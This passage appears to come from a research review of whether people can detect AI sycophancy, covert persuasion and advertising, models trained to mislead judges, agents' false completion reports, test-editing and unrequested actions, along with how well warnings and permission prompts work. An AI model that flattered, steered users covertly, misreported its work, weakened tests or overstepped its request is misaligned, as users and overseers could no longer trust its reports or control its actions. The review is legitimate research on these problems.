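With the more sycophantic assistant, most of the convergence disappeared, and the gap between the two sides was about the same as without AI. This assistant chose 77% of its considerations to support the person's leaning. It also mentioned fewer facts and gave the correct answer less often. It therefore seems harmless on this measure when compared with no AI, but it left out useful information that the ordinary assistant gave people.

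That distinction largely reconciles the two experiments. Batista and Griffiths found that an ordinary model did much worse than unbiased evidence, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary model did somewhat better than no conversation. An adviser who leans towards the client's view can be better than no adviser and still be worse than an impartial one.

The AI's contribution also differed between tasks. In the number puzzle, it only supplied the next example, and the person's guess could influence which one it chose. With a tax bill, an assistant may approve of someone's rough estimate but still work through the tax bands and arrive at a different figure. Conlon and Schwardmann found more convergence when the assistant raised more objective facts or opposing arguments, and, on tasks with a right answer, when it mentioned a number close to that answer. These are correlations, but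 they suggest that people learned from what the assistant told them.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but about three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant in the experiment. The test covered only each model's first reply, so some may become more agreeable over a long conversation.

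*Does Sycophancy Change Decisions?* by Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) also examined decisions made with AI help. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) reports that the study found sycophantic responses significantly shift people's choices. This fits the difference between Conlon and Schwardmann's two assistants. A shifted choice isn't necessarily a worse one, so the finding doesn't settle whether sycophancy does harm.

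### Can people allow for the slant?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect AI to agree with them and correct for the amount of sycophancy they are used to, but that an unexpected increase misleads them. Suppose an assistant usually offers eight arguments about a plan, and five of them are favourable when the plan is middling. A user who has learned this will read five favourable arguments as neutral and three as a bad sign. If a new version gives six favourable arguments for the same plan, the user will mistake the change for an endorsement.

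A manager who discounts all praise from AI can correct for sycophancy without knowing which compliments are undeserved. This may be why people who are poor at detecting sycophancy can still make reasonable decisions.

The evidence that people corrected for the assistant's slant is thin. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, as would happen if experience had taught them to correct for it. But they also found the conversations much more useful, so they may have paid more attention to the assistant's information.

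Other theoretical work gives less reason for optimism. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a model by MIT researchers in which even people who know a chatbot is biased towards agreement can't fully discount its replies, because they still contain real information. It compares the chatbot to a prosecutor who presents only evidence that favours conviction. The prosecutor can still secure more convictions, even though the judge knows the evidence is one-sided.

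Discounting what an assistant says also doesn't reveal the evidence it left out. In the invented number puzzle, someone who knew that the agent picked examples to fit their guess could ignore 8-10-12 and remain 60% sure. They would avoid false confidence but be no closer to finding the rule. Likewise, a manager who distrusts the list of four fast-growing companies still doesn't know how many others failed.

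### Blunt and friendly feedback

The experiment closest to office writing found no clear effect on the finished work. For *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four versions of an assistant from GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one was mildly sycophantic, one was strongly sycophantic, and one had no added instructions.

The researchers first tested the assistants without human participants. All four had about the same general knowledge, scoring between 53% and 54% on neutral questions. In another test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the assistants' answers and argued for incorrect or alternative ones, and the assistants differed greatly in how readily they gave up a correct answer. After this pressure, the accuracy-first assistant was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary model 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic one 44.7% and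 the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

Naveed and Fain then had 198 people each write two complaint emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Participants wrote a first draft alone, got at least two rounds of feedback from one of the assistants and revised the email themselves. An AI grader scored the drafts from 0 to 5 without knowing which assistant had given the feedback.

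Scores rose by an average of 0.30 points between the first and final drafts. The gain was 0.34 with the accuracy-first assistant, 0.29 with the ordinary model, 0.32 with the mildly sycophantic one and 0.24 with the strongly sycophantic one. Final scores did not differ significantly between the assistants after adjusting for first-draft quality. People with the accuracy-first assistant added about 15 words to their emails, compared with 7 for those with the mildly sycophantic one, but the extra text didn't detectably improve the emails.

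These results don't show that the four assistants were equally useful. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the accuracy-first assistant and the ordinary model ran from −0.13 to +0.18 points. The upper end is about 60% of the average gain, so the experiment could have missed an advantage that matters. It also had no group that revised without an assistant, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the feedback rather than from rereading the draft.

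The task also gave sycophancy little opportunity to do damage. Participants had a list of points that the email had to cover, so they could check for omissions themselves. All four assistants, including the strongly sycophantic one, had instructions to help improve drafts and permission to point out problems with grammar, clarity and completeness. Even an assistant that avoids contradicting people can suggest adding an order number. A business plan based on a bad assumption would be a harder test, because useful feedback might require telling the author that the central idea is wrong.

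In a separate study, 200 people each used one of the same four assistants to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. People rated the accuracy-first assistant lower than the ordinary model on respect (by 0.78 points out of 5, after adjustment), satisfaction (0.64) and trust (0.52). They changed their opinions at similar rates whichever assistant they used. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant and 3.6% of those with the ordinary model, although the evidence for an overall difference among the four assistants was borderline.

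A company that chose its assistant by user ratings might therefore reject the one that best withstands pressure. But the ratings came from discussions of opinion, while the accuracy scores came from factual tests with a simulated user. Naveed and Fain didn't test whether people would still prefer the ordinary model after seeing it abandon a correct answer. The accuracy-first assistant also had instructions to be brief and skip unnecessary praise, so people may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement.

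People don't always want more sycophancy. Neither sycophantic assistant in Naveed and Fain's study got significantly better ratings than the ordinary model, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic assistant slightly less useful than the ordinary one.

### When agreement does the most damage

Agreement does little harm when the user is already right. Suppose that 80 of 100 plans are sound and an assistant approves all 100. It is right about 80, and all of the harm falls on the 20 people with flawed plans. A study that averaged all 100 results might find only a small effect. The harm was easier to see in the number puzzle and the debugging task, because the puzzle tempted people towards a wrong guess and the debugging task contained planted errors that people often misunderstood. In *The Hidden Cost Of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene are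 particularly concerned about less knowledgeable users, who are presumably more likely to start with a mistaken belief.

A mistaken belief is also more likely to survive if the AI is the only check on it. Participants in the number puzzle had no other source to check, while the people writing emails had a list of requirements to check against. At work, the opposing evidence that an agreeable reply leaves out can come from a colleague who hasn't seen the assistant's verdict, or from records the assistant didn't select.

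Slow or unclear results probably make the problem worse, though the evidence is indirect. Participants in the puzzle completed three rounds without learning whether their guesses were right. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected far more wrong answers when they had immediate feedback, but they also had a financial incentive. The experiments on agreement lasted from a few minutes to about an hour, too short for participants to experience the consequences of a bad decision. Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy are running an experiment on how people respond to different levels of sycophancy when AI advises them on economically important decisions.

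The sales forecast combines all of these risks. The growth assumption is probably wrong, the manager may have no other reviewer before the finance director, and the sales figures that could disprove it won't arrive for months. A clerk who asks the same assistant to confirm a tax calculation is much safer, because the clerk can check it against the published tax rates that afternoon.

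## Can users tell when a model is pursuing something other than what they asked for?

Besides telling users what they want to hear, a model can work towards something they never asked for, such as selling a product or making unfinished work look complete. Users mostly miss this when all they see is fluent text. They have a better chance of noticing when they can test the result, for example by checking whether a web page does what the model said it would. Several large experiments cover hidden opinions and covert advertising, but there seem to be none on whether users notice an agent that weakens a test to pass it.

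### Writing help with a hidden opinion

In the best-known early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that used GPT-3, a model from 2020, to suggest how to continue their text. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

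People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue for the assistant's position in their posts. Convenience explained some of this, since the effect was largest among people who finished quickly, but it was still clear among those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences. Their opinions also shifted, though less. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the assistant favourable to social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The shift was about 0.2 standard deviations towards the assistant's position, whether the assistant was for or against social media.

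Few people noticed the slant. When it matched their view, only 10% disagreed that the assistant's suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". When it opposed their view, 30% disagreed, and more than half still agreed. Users evidently notice a slant more easily when it goes against their opinion, which is also when they are less likely to accept it.

These percentages only roughly measure how many people noticed the slant. A suggestion can be one-sided and still seem reasonable, so someone who saw the slant might have agreed with the statement anyway. No group used a balanced assistant, so the experiment can't show how often people would report a slant that wasn't there. Jakesch and colleagues also made the slant strong on purpose, which should have made it easier to spot than a mild bias in an ordinary writing tool.

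### Covert promotion

A more recent experiment tested whether people could spot a chatbot that was trying to sell them something. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a large catalogue to receive afterwards. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher. Others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

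Afterwards, people said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were actually sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. The detection score in the table is the average of these scores.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
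| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the persuading chatbot roughly tripled that rate. Only 22.3% of its users reported any bias, and the figure was 14.6% when the chatbot had instructions to hide its purpose. Those who noticed bias could usually identify the books it had promoted.

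The scores also allow a rough estimate of d′. About 10% of people reported bias when the chatbot only showed sponsored books first (3.6 ÷ 37.6, since 37.6% of the books they named were sponsored). If we treat that 10% as the false alarm rate, d′ is about 0.5 for the openly persuasive chatbot and 0.2 for the one that hid its purpose. The true values may be slightly higher, because the comparison chatbot was a little biased too.

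The warning and labels nearly doubled the score for detecting the promotion, but the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The chatbot had less influence when it hid the promotion, but it still shifted choices much more than placement alone did.

Choosing a sponsored book did people little harm, because the researchers had picked those books at random. About the same share of people in every group kept their book instead of taking a dollar. Once they learned which books were sponsored, roughly 5 percentage points fewer of those who had talked to a persuading chatbot wanted to keep theirs. An office assistant that steered a buyer towards an expensive supplier could do more harm, although a professional buyer would be more likely to compare prices.

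Users can sometimes avoid being steered towards a sponsored product without noticing the promotion. An earlier study had found that most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight, at roughly twice the price, when the company running the chatbot gently nudged them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the test on 12 models and tested additions that a non-technical user could make to the request. The most effective addition cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models. As the title suggests, asking for a table is enough to make a large difference. A table puts the prices side by side, so buyers can see how much more the sponsored flight costs even if they suspect nothing.

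### Answers trained to win approval

In both of these experiments, somebody told the model what to push. Training can also unintentionally teach a model to make wrong answers convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgements, and adjust the first model so that its answers score higher.

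People sometimes approve wrong answers. Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 65%. The model could raise that rate to 75% by getting 70% of its answers right, or, with no gain in accuracy, by making its wrong answers persuasive enough that raters approve 60% of them. Training that rewards only approval rewards both changes equally.

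Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect with two small models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes for each story question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

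After training, people approved the models' output more often, although it was hardly more accurate than before.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong output accepted before training | Wrong output accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

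The students' catch rate for programs therefore fell from about 70% to 52%. They spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the drop. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. The model had learned to pass simple tests because Wen and colleagues rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests available, a choice based on a pilot study in which students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

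The study has since drawn serious criticism. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the reward models for the story questions weren't given the stories. The model being trained was given only the first part of each story, which lacked the answer in about 86–88% of cases. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could earn rewards mainly by learning to sound convincing. When the researchers gave both models the full text, used a newer model and made other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the problem disappeared.

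The researchers who reran the original study used only one of its three setups and did not repeat its tests with people. They also accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. The people who judged answers in the original study did accept more wrong ones, so the study is still good evidence that output tuned to please a judge who can't check it will fool other people too. However, it is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces such output.

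Later studies had mixed results. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for changing a listener's belief. In one set of tests with stubborn listeners, the number of invented claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six, though this count doesn't measure how many a person would catch. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) found that training a misaligned model on examples of persuasive text increased the attitude change it produced in people by 0.30 standard deviations, but further training on preferences did not increase it further.

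### When an agent reports that the work is done

With an agent, the user often sees only a final report, not the work or the reasoning, so much depends on who checks that report and how. Yang and colleagues describe a user who wanted a web page to offer internet domains in a dropdown list. The agent changed one form and the server code behind it, confirmed that the software still built, and reported "All changes are in place." But the page had separate controls for adding and editing entries, which still had plain text boxes.

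| Who or what checks | What the check involves | What it would find |
|---|---|---|
| Non-programmer | Reading the report | Nothing wrong |
| Non-programmer | Opening the page and trying to add an entry | A text box where the list should be |
| Programmer | Searching the code for every place where a user enters a domain | Two controls that the agent didn't change |
| Build | Confirming that the code can be assembled into a program | Nothing wrong |
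| Automatic test of the page | Opening both controls and looking for a list | The fault, if somebody thought to write this test |

The non-programmer can catch this false report as well as anyone, because the fault is visible on the page. Other faults aren't visible. In another case, an agent had to make sure that certain database tables all had the same indexes, which help a program find records quickly. Two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete," but its code skipped some existing tables. The page would look normal to a non-programmer, though it might become slow months later.

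Software can also compare the report with the log of what the agent did. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this using GPT-6 Astra and a list of the ways reports tend to go wrong. It flagged 87.0% of unfaithful claims and 2.2% of faithful ones (d′ of about 3.1). When the same model was asked to find unfaithful claims without the list, it flagged 59.7% of unfaithful claims and 4.2% of faithful ones (d′ of about 2.0). People have done far worse on the tasks reviewed so far, with a best d′ of about 1.2, but they usually had no log to compare the answer with. Yang and colleagues also left out claims that the records couldn't settle.

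*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined how often people catch work that only looks finished. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted error but passed all the supplied checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions.

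Participants fixed the error in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. The rate was 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. In 79% of the failed cases, the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

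In 65 of the 71 cases, people did something beyond running the supplied checks, but in 23 of those it was something general, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own work. One billing program, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning an example without a refund could not reveal this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. In five cases, people produced a result that revealed the error but didn't realise what it meant.

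These were ordinary programming errors with no hidden aim, and the results don't show how often people wrongly rejected sound code. The experiment is still the closest evidence on false completion reports, because in both cases the user sees work that looks finished and passes its checks. An accountant who asks an agent to build a billing tool may be more likely than a programmer to think of the refund test, but less able to read the code.

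Knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't mean users can find them. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 non-developers, novice developers and professionals who let AI write their code. All three groups were similarly aware of its limitations, but the professionals checked its output more consistently. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 518 first-hand accounts, found that people often skipped testing or left it to the AI. Both studies rely on what people said they did.

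### What real coding sessions show

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 38% of the episodes the agent had broken an explicit instruction, in 23% it had misreported its own work, and in 10% it had gone beyond the request, for example by rewriting code when the developer had only asked a question. Some episodes could fall into more than one group. Where the conversation showed how the problem was resolved, the agent had corrected itself unprompted in only 3% of cases.

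The study counted only problems developers raised, so it can't show how many they missed. From February 2025 to April 2026, developers objected less often overall, but a growing share of their objections were about agents breaking instructions or misreporting their work. That could mean agents improved faster at writing code than at describing it, or that users became better at spotting false reports.

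*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that developers interrupted or objected to their agents in about half of all turns. Many objections concern taste or a change of plan, so they don't necessarily show vigilance. In sessions where the agent wrote almost all the code, developers kept 65% of what it produced, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that this may reflect better code or less scrutiny. Which explanation is right matters more as such sessions become common. Among open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs, the share of these sessions grew from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% within eight months.

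An agent's admission that something is missing seems much more reliable than its claim that everything works, which may help users decide which reports to check. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested whether coding agents could build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with records of what they had done. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion.

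A user who reads only that all tests pass can't tell whether the agent repaired the program or weakened the tests. In *Truthgate* (2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, tried to repair programs whose tests contradicted each other, so no honest repair could pass them all. When the task didn't forbid editing tests, the model edited the contradictory test and declared the work done in nine of 12 runs. All nine reports mentioned the edit, and the model didn't hide a failure in any of the 36 runs. A user would have needed to read the whole report, but not the code, to learn of the edit. Stronger models may behave differently, and the study involved no users.

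### Approving actions one at a time

Many agents ask for permission before they act, which gives users a chance to stop unwanted actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people without professional software backgrounds. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving things like email, payments and private files. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for.

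One group approved or rejected every action. Another first set standing rules, such as "never" or "ask" for anything that spent money. People in the second group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. In that group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, 133 of them with a person's approval. The 148 are about 60% of the total if each of the group's 35 members faced all seven unrequested actions. The group that decided case by case blocked 20 percentage points more, so roughly 40% of unrequested actions still went ahead.

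Some users may have noticed that an action went beyond the request and approved it because they thought it was useful. The simulation can't distinguish them from users who didn't notice. Also, nobody lost real money or messages.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's announcement about its coding agent, reports a much larger test with a far lower catch rate. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and partway through each session one permission request was replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

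The two experiments probably got different results in large part because bad requests were much rarer in Anthropic's. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulation were unrequested, while Anthropic's testers faced a single dangerous command among many routine ones. Yan's participants had also just practised judging examples. Anthropic's testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage anything they cared about. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it used the finding to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

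In ordinary use, according to Anthropic, people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests are probably safe, but it can be combined with the experiment for a rough estimate. If the 3% that people reject were all sound, and the testers rejected sound requests at the same rate, then

d′ = z(0.136) − z(0.03) = −1.10 − (−1.88) ≈ 0.8

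and the criterion c is about 1.5. On these assumptions, people have some ability to recognise a dangerous command but are extremely reluctant to reject anything.

Interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest why. One software practitioner described clicking through repeated permission requests without looking closely, and another sometimes switched them off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Plans come up less often than permission requests and describe the work in terms users care about. However, many rejections probably reflect a preference for a different approach rather than a suspicion that something is wrong.

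Unrequested actions can look like helpful persistence. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check stopped it. An employee who saw only a request to upload the report might well have approved it, since that was the task.

### Mistake or misaligned aim?

Even a user who catches the agent doing this can't easily tell why it happened. The agent may have failed to identify the site as public, or its training may have rewarded finishing the task more than respecting limits. A model with the goal of leaking the report would make the same request. The sales manager whose assistant opened the records of nine branches but reported reading twelve can't easily tell the cause either.

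A single output seldom shows whether a model is pursuing something else, because the competing explanations predict similar outputs. Suppose one supplier in five pays for promotion. An unbiased assistant recommends a paying supplier 20% of the time, and a biased one does so 60% of the time. One such recommendation therefore triples the odds of bias. If a manager initially put the probability of bias at 1%, it is now about 3%. After five such recommendations in a row, on unrelated purchases, the odds have grown by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, and the probability is about 71%.

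These figures are invented, but they show why a pattern is more informative than a single incident. Even a clear pattern shows only that the assistant is biased. The bias might come from the company that runs the assistant, the assistant's training data or a faulty search tool.

Researchers also struggle to identify causes, even with better evidence than any user has. Tang and colleagues had the whole conversation for each episode but couldn't determine the cause of about 48% of the false reports. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a tool that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It did little better than guessing on their own model, though it worked very well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. *Truthgate* shows that people could also see deception where there is none. Someone who looked only at the file records would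 have counted nine lies, when the model had disclosed every edit.

A user can make a useful report without knowing the cause. The manager can write down the request, the assistant's claim to have read all twelve sets of records, and the log that lists nine. Somebody with access to the system can then repeat the task, read the assistant's hidden instructions and look for the same fault elsewhere. Calling the problem a lie or a glitch would be speculation, and dismissing it as a glitch is more harmful if it means that nobody reports it. A developer who receives similar reports from several offices may see a pattern that no single manager could.

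## Do warnings and lessons about AI help people resist errors and flattery?

People report a fault only if something makes them doubt the output, and the easiest way to encourage doubt is to tell them beforehand what can go wrong. An employer can do this with a warning above the chat window or a short lesson for staff, but both have had mixed results. Warning users that a chatbot is trying to persuade them has weakened its influence, but warning them that it may flatter them has had no reliable effect on how they judge themselves. In one small experiment, a short lesson made students more suspicious of AI but no better at telling good answers from bad.

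### A warning above the chat

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Everyone used the same version of GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Only the banner above the chat differed between groups. One group saw no banner, and a second read "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third read that the chatbot was AI and that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The last group saw the same warning as the third, plus a sentence saying that such behaviour had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

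The table gives each group's difference from the group with no banner, in standard deviations.

| Rating after the chat | "AI, not human" | Sycophancy warning | Warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | No significant change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Chatbot seems objective | No significant change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Would use it again | No significant change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
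| "I was in the right" | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willing to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Both sycophancy warnings significantly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but neither significantly changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. The change in opinion was small, at 0.11 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who had seen the warning would rate the chatbot less objective than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

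Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between how people perceive a sycophantic AI and how much it influences them, but their results support this less firmly than the paper's title suggests. The warnings lowered the AI's perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief that they were right by 0.08 or 0.09. These effects are nearly the same size, although only the change in perceived objectivity was statistically significant.

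Before the experiment, the researchers also set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter. The sycophancy warning could still have a small benefit, because its 95% confidence intervals include a fall of up to 0.19 in people's belief that they were right and a rise of up to 0.17 in their willingness to repair the conflict. The clearest failure was the longest warning's effect on willingness to repair, where the interval rules out any improvement above 0.09.

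Ye, Kraut and Rathje also tested warnings of this kind. They give their conclusion in the title of their 2026 paper, *Individual-level interventions against sycophantic AI reduce its appeal but not its persuasiveness*.

### Why a warned user may still be influenced

Ibrahim and colleagues offer three possible explanations. First, a warning may change people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery works through the feeling of being understood and cared for. This fits the finding that people felt just as understood and validated with a warning as without one. Second, people may accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them. Third, the warning may give people a false sense that they understand the system, which makes them rely on it more. The experiment didn't test these explanations against each other.

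Another possibility is that the warning can't supply the other person's perspective when the chatbot leaves it out. In their earlier experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective. A user who has read the warning may discount the chatbot's approval and still not consider how the other person saw the argument.

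A theoretical model also gives reason to doubt that knowing about a bias is enough to resist it. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) developed the model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, and United Nations University explained it by comparing a chatbot to a prosecutor.

An invented example shows how the prosecutor's method works. Of 100 business plans, 30 are sound. A manager adopts a plan only if it is at least 50% likely to be sound, so without advice the manager adopts none. An assistant then approves all 30 sound plans and 30 of the 70 weak ones. The manager knows these approval rates exactly and correctly calculates that an approved plan has a 50% chance of being sound, so the manager adopts all 60 approved plans, half of which are weak. A banner saying that the assistant "may agree" with its user gives the manager far less information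 than the approval rates do.

### Warnings that reduced persuasion

Warnings have worked better against chatbots that try to change people's political opinions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) report two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants read a short warning that AI can make honest mistakes, that people can prompt it to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present only one side of an issue. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that tried to change their view.

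Across the two experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut the change in people's attitudes by 48%, but the figure depends on the averaging method. The pooled reduction was 2.06 points on a 100-point scale, while attitudes in the groups without a warning moved by an average of 8.42 points, which would make the reduction about a quarter. The two averages weight the topics differently, so the evidence that warnings helped is stronger than the evidence that they halved the effect.

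Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning. The warnings also didn't significantly lower people's trust in generative AI as a whole, so people can evidently resist AI on a particular subject without becoming hostile to it in general.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British participants talk to a chatbot that promoted a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label, one saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and one saw that label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including which position to argue for and that it should hide its aim.

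People's attitudes moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position without a label, 13.1 points with the label and 6.3 points with the instructions. People who saw the instructions also rated the conversation as more manipulative and said they had silently argued back more.

The plain label probably failed because people already knew they had been talking to an AI. In every group, 98% or 99% knew this, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label mistakenly remembered one. This matters for regulation because the European Union's AI Act has, since August 2026, required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. Ibrahim and colleagues' "AI, not human" banner had no detectable effect either.

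One reason a warning works against political persuasion but not clearly against flattery may be the direction in which the chatbot pushes. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the chatbot argued against the participant's initial position unless that position was close to the middle of the scale. People who distrusted it could keep their original view. A flattering chatbot agrees with the user, so someone who distrusts it and keeps their original view still believes they were right.

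Suppose the sales manager is 70% confident in the plan. If a hostile assistant lowers that confidence to 50%, ignoring the assistant restores 20 percentage points. If a flattering assistant raises it to 75%, ignoring the assistant removes only 5 points, and the plan has had no additional scrutiny.

It is also unclear how much the flattery influenced people, and therefore how much influence the warnings could have removed. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people how right they felt after the chat but not before it, and everyone used the sycophantic model. Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment doesn't settle this, because it compared flattery with criticism, and much of the difference may have come from the criticism.

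But the direction of the push can't be the whole explanation, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that the effect of disclosure depended on how much people had supported the policy at the start.

The content of the warning may matter as well. The political warnings told people that an AI could have, or did have, instructions to persuade them. The sycophancy banners described only a tendency, although the chatbot in that experiment also had hidden instructions to take the user's side. A fairer comparison would show people those instructions. But an ordinary office assistant may flatter because of how its developers trained it, with no such instruction to disclose.

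Even a specific disclosure doesn't always work. The warning and "Sponsored" labels in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment did not significantly reduce sponsored choices.

### From personal advice to office work

The experiments on flattery warnings dealt with personal conflicts, so in some respects they are a poor guide to the workplace. At work, a warning that changes perception only slightly could prevent a serious mistake if it prompts the sales manager to compare the growth assumption with past sales.

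Conlon and Schwardmann's participants benefited slightly from ordinary AI advice, but the researchers don't rule out harm in other settings, such as politics and conflicts between groups. They call for research into where the information an AI provides outweighs its tendency to confirm what people already think. A disagreement between two colleagues seems closer to the personal conflicts, while a tax calculation seems closer to the tasks where advice helped.

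Other differences make warnings look less promising at work. Participants saw the banner during one conversation, while an employee might see it hundreds of times. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that even their more effective disclosure may weaken with repetition, and the results for permission requests suggest that people stop examining messages that appear too often. Employees also can't always check an answer.

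Warnings about plain errors apply more directly to most office work. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) gave people simulated AI advice on classifying images, with tasks such as sorting geometric shapes and deciding whether a picture was real or AI-generated. They made the advice worse during part of the experiment. They told some participants to stay sceptical and review every piece of advice.

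*Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, an account by TRR 318, the research centre behind the study, reports that instructions to be sceptical barely changed how people used the AI's advice and tended to make their performance worse. The instructions added little to what people learned from the advice itself. People noticed when its quality declined and trusted the AI less, but their trust didn't fully return when the advice improved.

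A warning can also change behaviour without making people more aware of a problem. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), an experiment with 150 people on manipulative tactics in AI conversations, a just-in-time warning made people less likely to comply, but they didn't flag more manipulation or report being more aware of it afterwards. A company that counted only flags would have missed the warning's effect.

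### Short lessons and general suspicion

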